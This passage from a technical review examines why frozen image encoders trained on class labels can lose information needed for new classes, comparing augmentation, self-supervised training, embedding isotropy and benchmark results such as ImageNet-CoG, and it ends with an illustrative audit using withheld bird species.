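A higher share retained doesn't guarantee higher accuracy, since a network whose layers were all equally poor would retain 100 per cent. The researchers therefore also multiplied accuracy above chance on the known classes by accuracy above chance on the other datasets. Augmentation raised this product from 0.15 to 0.25, so the improvement in retention did not come from weaker networks. Larger images had a small effect on the share retained but a large effect on the product.

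Augmentation can also remove information, as recolouring did with the birds in the section on lost dimensions, but crops and flips are fairly unlikely to remove anything the ornithologist needs.

### Training without class labels

Self-supervised encoders never receive a label that treats puppies and adult dogs as equivalent, and the usual comparison suggests that this helps. DINO, a self-supervised method, did considerably better on new classes than RSB-A1, a supervised ResNet-50 optimised for ImageNet. Sariyildiz and colleagues tested both against their own two supervised encoders, t-ReX and t-ReX*, which combine multi-crop with a projection head and replace the classifier's weights with class means. The table shows the accuracy of the frozen ResNet-50 encoders in per cent. iNaturalist contains 8,142 classes of living things.

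| Encoder | Class labels | ImageNet | Cars | Aircraft | iNaturalist 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSB-A1 | Yes | 79.8 | 54.0 | 47.1 | 34.9 |
| DINO | No | 74.8 | 67.4 | 62.5 | 41.9 |
| t-ReX | Yes | 78.0 | 74.2 | 67.3 | 45.8 |
| t-ReX* | Yes | 80.2 | 64.7 | 55.5 | 36.0 |

t-ReX beat DINO on both ImageNet and the new tasks, although it had used labels and trained for 100 epochs instead of 800. Even plain softmax with multi-crop, at 1.23, came close to DINO's average transfer score of 1.26. Much of DINO's advantage over older supervised encoders may therefore have come from its augmentation and projection head. On the hardest of five groups of new ImageNet classes, however, DINO was still slightly ahead, with 57.6 per cent against 57.2.

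The two supervised encoders also show that the trade-off remains. t-ReX*, whose head has one hidden layer, is 2.2 points better on ImageNet and 9.5 points worse on cars than t-ReX, whose head has three.

The 2024 study found a similar pattern in eight pretrained encoders, five self-supervised and three supervised. The late layers of most encoders in both groups showed no loss. Harun and colleagues caution that self-supervised methods use stronger augmentation than their own experiments did, so it is unclear how much the objective itself contributes. They also cite work that attributes the better generalisation of CLIP, which learns from images paired with text, to larger and more varied training data. Comparing such encoders as published can't separate the effect of the type of supervision from that of the data.

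But self-supervision can use unlabelled pictures of the new classes, a practical advantage that these comparisons don't measure. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) trained encoders directly on pictures of galaxies and got better results than with DINOv2 and DINOv3 encoders trained on natural images. An ornithologist with thousands of unlabelled bird photographs could do the same, but would have to train a new encoder.

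### Should the embeddings be evenly spread?

*LeJEPA* argues that embeddings should vary equally in all directions if nobody knows what they will be used for. Balestriero and LeCun compare two embeddings that span the same features and have the same total variance, but only one has equal variance in every direction. They prove that there is always some task on which a linear probe with a penalty on large weights is more biased when trained on the uneven embedding.

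An example with two directions shows why. A probe with penalty λ recovers a fraction v/(v + λ) of a signal along a direction with variance v. In the example below, the total variance is 2 and λ is 0.1 in the same units.

| Variance in the two directions | Signal along the first | Signal along the second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 91% | 91% |
| 1.9 and 0.1 | 95% | 50% |

If any task is possible and only the worst result counts, the even embedding is better, scoring 91 per cent against 50 for the uneven one. But if all the tasks depend on the first direction, the uneven embedding is better. For example, an embedding used only to sort birds doesn't need to vary as much with lawns and lighting as with plumage. With a few labelled examples per species, that extra variation would mostly add noise.

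A second result is that spreading the variance evenly minimises the total variance of an unpenalised probe's weights, which is 2 units in the first row and about 10.5 in the second. This doesn't make the predictions better, however, because an unpenalised least-squares probe can undo the rescaling, as it can with whitening.

Balestriero and LeCun extend the argument to nearest-neighbour and kernel methods, which average the labels of nearby examples. Under further regularity conditions, they conclude that the best distribution with a given total variance is an isotropic Gaussian, a bell curve of the same width in every direction. For kernel methods, their formula is an upper bound on the bias, so the distribution that minimises the bound may not minimise the bias itself.

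For new classes, the theorem's most important assumption is that both embeddings span the same features, so it compares two arrangements of the same information. Equal variance can make a faint distinction easier for a simple probe to use, but it can't restore an erased one.

*LeJEPA* trains by pulling together the embeddings of different views of a photograph, with an added penalty called SIGReg. SIGReg projects a batch of embeddings onto random directions and measures how far each projection is from a standard bell curve. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, tested how well SIGReg detects lost dimensions. They constructed batches of 256 embeddings with 64 numbers each, confined them to 32 dimensions, and adjusted them to minimise the penalty. The statistical test behind SIGReg still accepted 90 per cent of these batches as evenly spread. Using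 larger batches improved detection, but adding more random directions didn't.

They also argue that spreading embeddings evenly conflicts with the other half of the loss, which penalizes disagreement between views of the same photograph. In an isotropic Gaussian, the length of an embedding is independent of its direction. But if all views of photograph i have the same length ρ_i, the penalty is proportional to Σ ρ_i²·D_i, where D_i measures how much their directions differ. Suppose two photographs have D values of 0.1 and 0.4, and one must have length 1 and the other length 2. If the first is longer, the sum is 4 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.8. If the second is longer, it is 1.7. Training therefore tends to shorten the embeddings of ambiguous photographs. These tend to lie in particular directions, between two classes, so length tends to depend on direction.

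To test whether this dependence is harmful, Das and Chaudhari replaced SIGReg with separate penalties on lengths and directions. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a linear probe reached 78.9 per cent accuracy with SIGReg and 81.0 with the new penalties. Accuracy fell to 80.0 when they completed the isotropic Gaussian target by also requiring length and direction to be independent. The encoders had trained on unlabelled photographs of these 100 classes, so the result provides little evidence about classes absent from training.

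### The choices compared

The ratings in the last column reflect how well the experiments isolate each choice and how different the new classes were from the known ones.

| Choice | What it preserves | Cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-class contrastive term | Subclasses under a broad label | None seen on known classes; needs augmentation and a well-chosen weight | Moderate for subclasses, weak for unrelated classes |
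| Added autoencoder | Details needed to reconstruct the image | A second network and a longer embedding | Moderate, from one set of experiments |
| Discarded projection head | Variation that the head removes | 0.3 to 1.4 points on ImageNet for deeper heads, against plain softmax | Strong with cosine softmax, modest with plain softmax |
| Earlier layer | Features that later layers compress | None on known classes; labelled examples to choose the layer | Strong for small images, weak for large pretrained encoders |
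| More classes | Distinctions shared with new classes | More labelling and a harder training task | Moderate; one controlled experiment |
| Finer labels | The distinctions that the labels name | More expensive labelling | Weak; mostly theoretical |
| Augmentation | Features that survive crops and flips | None seen overall; can remove features such as colour | Strong; 256 controlled pairs |
| No class labels | Differences that labels would ignore | About 3 to 5 points on ImageNet for DINO | Mixed, because the training recipes also differ |
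| Evenly spread embeddings | Access to faint distinctions | Variance spent on irrelevant features when the tasks are known | Proof for the worst case, disputed in practice |

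## Under which distribution shifts is caution needed, and how can it be checked?

Caution is most needed when a frozen encoder has to separate new classes that are unlike its known ones, or subtypes that shared a label in training. Less caution is needed when the classes stay the same and only their appearance changes. The most direct check is to withhold whole classes from training and test the encoder on them. Accuracy on known classes can't reveal the problem, because it can rise while accuracy on new classes falls.

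### Three kinds of shift

If the dog-breed encoder has to recognise its known breeds in fog, it still needs only information about breed, so losing the difference between puppies and adults does no harm. But losing a backup cue for breed could hurt its accuracy. For example, if coat colour alone separates the breeds in the training photographs, the encoder may not encode ear shape, which would still be visible in fog. There is little evidence that tighter clustering causes this kind of loss. When Kornblith and colleagues changed the appearance of images but kept the classes, the objectives with greater class separation usually did slightly better than softmax.

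If the encoder instead has to tell puppies from adults, it needs the variation within each known class, which neural collapse removes. There is strong evidence that training on coarse labels shrinks this variation, but mixed evidence that the variation disappears completely. Yang and colleagues could still separate merged classes that looked very different, but not ones that looked similar.

An encoder trained to tell bird species apart needs directions that separate them, and dogs may hardly vary along those directions. There is strong evidence that frozen features work less well as new classes become more distant from the training classes. There is weaker evidence that tight clustering is the reason, because few experiments change only the clustering.

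A detector may not show which kind of shift has occurred. *A Shared Encoder Is Not a Shared Task* (2026) tested a frozen vision transformer with 50 known CIFAR-100 classes. Novelty scores for individual images barely distinguished new classes from altered photographs of known classes, with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.68. A statistic computed over whole batches reached 0.98, but it relied partly on the probability the classifier assigned to each image's label, and users often have no labels for incoming images.

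### New classes at increasing distances

The largest test of semantic distance here is ImageNet-CoG, a benchmark that Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Concept Generalization in Visual Representation Learning*. The known classes are the 1,000 usual ImageNet classes. The new ones come from the full ImageNet collection of 21,841 concepts, which a hierarchy of word meanings connects. The similarity of two concepts a and b is

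sim(a, b) = 2·IC(s) / (IC(a) + IC(b))

where s is the narrowest category that contains both. IC(c) is −log p(c), and p(c) is the share of all concepts that fall under c. Suppose a hierarchy has 10,000 concepts, including 100 birds and 2,500 animals. Wrens and sparrows then have a similarity of 0.5, while wrens and beagles have one of about 0.15.

The researchers ranked 5,146 eligible concepts by their similarity to the closest known class and formed five groups of 1,000, from nearest (level 1) to most distant (level 5). Each group has about 1.1 million training images, so accuracies are roughly comparable across groups. They froze 31 published encoders and trained a linear probe for each group.

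The table shows accuracy in per cent for four of them. CutMix is a ResNet-50 trained on images that combine parts of two photographs, with labels mixed to match. DeiT-S is a vision transformer of similar size.

| Encoder | Known classes | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.8 | 67.9 | 59.0 | 52.0 |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix | 78.3 | 64.8 | 54.7 | 45.8 |
| DeiT-S | 79.6 | 69.0 | 59.1 | 51.5 |
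| ResNet-50 with DINO (no labels) | 74.8 | 71.1 | 63.2 | 57.6 |

CutMix was 2.5 points better than the ordinary ResNet-50 on known classes but 6.2 points worse on the most distant ones. DINO was slightly worse on known classes but 5.6 points better at level 5. Accuracy fell at every step away from the known classes for all the encoders except CLIP, which gained half a point between levels 3 and 4.

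The distant classes could be harder to recognise, but that doesn't explain the whole decline. To check this, Sariyildiz and colleagues also fine-tuned the ordinary ResNet-50 on each group, and the frozen features fell further behind the fine-tuned network as distance increased.

The number of labelled examples also changed which encoder was best:

| Encoder | Level 1, one label | Level 1, four | Level 1, 64 | Level 5, one label | Level 5, four | Level 5, 64 |
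|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.9 | 42.4 | 59.6 | 12.2 | 23.4 | 41.5 |
| With CutMix | 29.1 | 41.9 | 56.9 | 11.4 | 20.6 | 36.4 |
| With DINO | 19.8 | 36.7 | 60.4 | 12.6 | 25.3 | 47.3 |

On the nearest classes, CutMix did best with one label per class but had lost its lead by four labels, and DINO overtook the ordinary ResNet-50 only between 32 and 64 labels. On the most distant classes, DINO did best, the ordinary ResNet-50 came second and CutMix did worst at every number of labels tested.

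This pattern fits the idea that class similarity and the number of examples explain why Goldblum et al. and Kornblith et al. reached opposite results. But the benchmark's results don't include a measure of how tightly each encoder clusters the known classes, so they can't show that clustering causes the pattern.

The groups also don't separate the three shifts perfectly. The selection rules excluded broader categories of the known classes but not their subtypes, so level 1 may contain some finer distinctions. A few "new" concepts also appeared, unlabeled, in the training photographs. Distance in the hierarchy is not the same as visual difference, and when the researchers regrouped the concepts by the similarity of their text descriptions, the distant groups were easier.

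### When labels hurt the discovery of new classes

The probes in ImageNet-CoG learn from labelled examples of the new classes, but an ornithologist may have only unlabelled photographs of unfamiliar species. Novel class discovery sorts such photographs into new classes using labelled images of known ones. *Category Discovery* (2025), a survey, also describes a more realistic version in which the unlabelled photographs show both known and new classes.

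Li, Otholt and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Knowledge May Hurt Novel Class Discovery Performance*, tested whether the labels help. They took 240 ImageNet classes from 30 broad categories, such as fruit and flowers, and split the categories into two halves. Each half had 90 labelled and 30 unlabelled classes, with six labelled and two unlabelled in each category.

Pairing sets from the same half gives high similarity, because labelled pineapples can then help with pears, while pairing sets from different halves gives low similarity. For medium similarity, the labelled classes came equally from both halves.

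They trained ResNet-18 networks on the known-class images, both with and without their labels. The table shows the percentage of new-class images that UNO, the most accurate method they tested, clustered correctly.

| Similarity | First set, images only | First set, with labels | Second set, images only | Second set, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 79.6 | 83.9 | 89.2 | 88.4 |
| Medium | 79.7 | 81.0 | 85.2 | 82.0 |
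| Low | 80.3 | 77.2 | 85.3 | 77.5 |

At low similarity, the known-class labels reduced accuracy by 3.1 and 7.8 points. The known-class images were still useful, since accuracy was only 70.5 and 71.9 per cent without any of them.

The two versions of UNO differ in more than their use of labels. The version with labels first trains only on images of known classes. The version without labels uses a self-supervised method for this stage and includes images of the new classes, which could be an advantage in itself.

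Li and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, in which every network started with self-supervised training and only the weight given to the labels in the next stage varied. At low similarity, ignoring the labels gave accuracy only about one point higher than relying on them fully, and a weight of a quarter was two to three points better than either. At high similarity, accuracy rose with the weight. These results support the idea that labels help less when the classes are less similar, but they suggest that labels do less harm than the table implies.

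Similarity also doesn't fully determine whether labels help, since two other methods did worse with labels at every level of similarity on these ImageNet classes. Because these methods keep training the encoder on images of the new classes, the results don't directly measure what a frozen encoder has lost.

### What raises and lowers the risk

Frozen features, coarse training labels and having few labels for the new task all raise the risk, although the CutMix results show that an encoder can lead with one label per class and later fall behind.

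Relying on distances alone is also risky. In experiments by Li and colleagues on the first unlabelled set, the accuracy of K-means, which groups embeddings only by distance, fell from 41.1 per cent at high similarity to 23.3 per cent at low similarity. The accuracy of UNO, which trains further, fell less, from 83.9 to 77.2 per cent.

The results at high similarity suggest that overlap between the known and new classes lowers the risk. Yoo and colleagues likewise found that encoders usually did better on new classes that resembled the training classes.

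Full fine-tuning also lowers the risk if it uses labels for the new classes, but fine-tuning on known classes can raise it. *SpectralGCD* (2026) describes a method that discovers new categories by comparing images with text concepts. Fine-tuning the method's text encoder as well as its image encoder slightly improved results on known bird species but made it worse at discovering new ones.

Broad pretraining probably helps too, but this is hard to test. In ImageNet-CoG, the three ResNet-50 encoders trained on the most web data reached 56.3 to 56.7 per cent at level 5, compared with 52.0 for the ordinary ResNet-50. Sariyildiz and colleagues warn that the web data may have included the supposedly new classes. DINO did slightly better without web data, so there are other ways to improve.

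### An audit with withheld classes

The table uses made-up numbers for a hypothetical ornithologist who has labelled photographs of 100 bird species and is choosing between two ways of training the same network. Encoder B trains for longer than encoder A and forms tighter clusters.

| Check | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on known species | 90% | 93% |
| Accuracy on withheld species with close relatives in training | 82% | 81% |
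| Accuracy on withheld species from withheld families | 74% | 62% |
| Known species that each withheld species falls on | 2 | 5 |
| Spectral decay | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Accuracy of the best earlier layer on withheld families | 76% | 75% |
| Withheld photographs accepted as known | 50% | 40% |

The ornithologist first withholds 20 whole species from training. Ten have close relatives among the 80 species that remain, and the other ten belong to families that are withheld entirely. Withholding only some photographs of each species would only test recognition of new photographs of known species. If the starting weights come from a network already trained on birds, some of the withheld species may not be new to it. The ornithologist also needs to withhold further species for choosing settings, because choosing them based on the final test would make the result look better than it is.

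The next step is to compare accuracy on known and withheld species. Each test should use a new probe, the same number of species and labelled examples, and photographs the encoder has not seen. Here, B is three points better than A on known species but 12 points worse on the withheld families. This shows that B is the worse choice for these distant species with this kind of probe, but not why. Ten species are a small sample, so the ornithologist should repeat the comparison with other families and new training runs.

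The drop from 90 to 74 per cent within encoder A is harder to interpret, because the withheld species may look more alike than the known ones. A network fine-tuned on the withheld species would provide a reference accuracy, as in ImageNet-CoG. Comparing A with B on the same species avoids most of this problem.

The ornithologist runs photographs of the withheld species through the classifier for the 80 known species to see which known species they fall on. The effective number of known species that a withheld species falls on is 1/P^s, where P^s is Liu and colleagues' probability that two images of a new class fall on the same known class. For example, an even split among five known species gives 5. B's higher number suggests more scattering, but the classifier could also be uncertain about every photograph. Checking which species the classifier chooses for each photograph helps distinguish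 the two.

The count also doesn't show whether the classifier assigns two withheld species to the same known ones. Li and colleagues measure this with transfer flow, which averages the squared differences between the distributions of known-class probabilities for each pair of new classes. It is zero only if these probabilities contain no information about which new class an image belongs to. On the first unlabelled set, it was 0.71 at high similarity, 0.54 at medium and 0.36 at low. Even a value of zero would not prove that two species have merged in the embedding, because the classifier ignores some of the embedding's directions.

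B also has a higher spectral decay, but this doesn't show that the lost directions would have separated the withheld species. Comparing spectra is more reliable between two versions of one network than between unrelated encoders. *Do Vision CIL Methods Transfer to Protein?* (2026) found that the condition number of within-class variation (the ratio of its largest to smallest variance) differed by about five orders of magnitude across frozen protein encoders.

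A more specific warning sign may come from the shape of each known class. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, project the embeddings onto random directions and find the smallest number of dimensions, N, at which the classes remain linearly separable at least half the time. For P classes,

N = P·D / (Ψ(1 + 1/R²))

where D is the effective dimension of each class's cloud of embeddings, R is its effective radius, and Ψ is a number between 0 and 1 called utility. With two classes, a D of 20, an R of 1 and a Ψ of 0.5, N is 40. Halving D lowers N to 20, so the known classes become easier to separate.

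Yet networks with a lower D or a lower Ψ tended to do worse on new classes. Chou and colleagues trained networks on data such as CIFAR-10 and tested them on other classes, such as those in CIFAR-100. Networks with nearly the same accuracy on known classes could perform very differently on new ones, and D and Ψ predicted these differences much better than known-class accuracy did.

They then compared two published sets of weights for each of 20 ImageNet architectures. The newer weights were always more accurate on ImageNet, but the older weights did better on new classes whenever they had higher D and Ψ. D and Ψ can be computed without photographs of new classes, so they are useful for an early check. But the two sets of weights came from different training recipes, so the result doesn't show that changing D or Ψ would improve transfer.

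Comparing layers helps show where a network loses information. In the invented case, a probe on B's best earlier layer reaches 75 per cent on the withheld families, compared with 62 per cent at the last layer. The earlier layer therefore contains information separating these species that later layers remove or make harder to use. If every layer did badly, we couldn't tell from this test whether the early layers had discarded the distinction or the photographs had never shown it clearly.

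In a transformer, the comparison should include the vectors for separate parts of the image as well as the vector for the whole image. *CANDOR* (2026) describes work by Muthyala and colleagues on small changes inserted into chest X-rays. Classifiers did no better than chance with the whole-image vector but detected the changes using only the vectors from the affected region. This shows that the choice of output can hide information, but not that training on class labels caused the loss.

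Finally, the ornithologist measures missed novelties, the share of photographs of withheld species that a detector accepts as known when its threshold accepts 95 per cent of photographs of known species. B misses fewer than A, although it is worse at telling the withheld species apart. The ornithologist should report this error separately for close relatives of the known species and for distant families, since an average could hide that a detector misses almost every close relative. The test should also include known species photographed at dusk or in fog, because otherwise a detector that reacts to poor light could appear to recognise new species.

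In this example, the ornithologist could use B's last layer to name known species and an earlier layer to learn new ones. If the final encoder is then trained on all 100 species, it will differ from the audited one and may do somewhat better on new species because it has learned more classes. If a published encoder's training data is undisclosed, outsiders can't confirm which classes are new to it. Testing it on photographs of species that are very rare online would be a reasonable substitute, but it could still do well because it saw those species in training.
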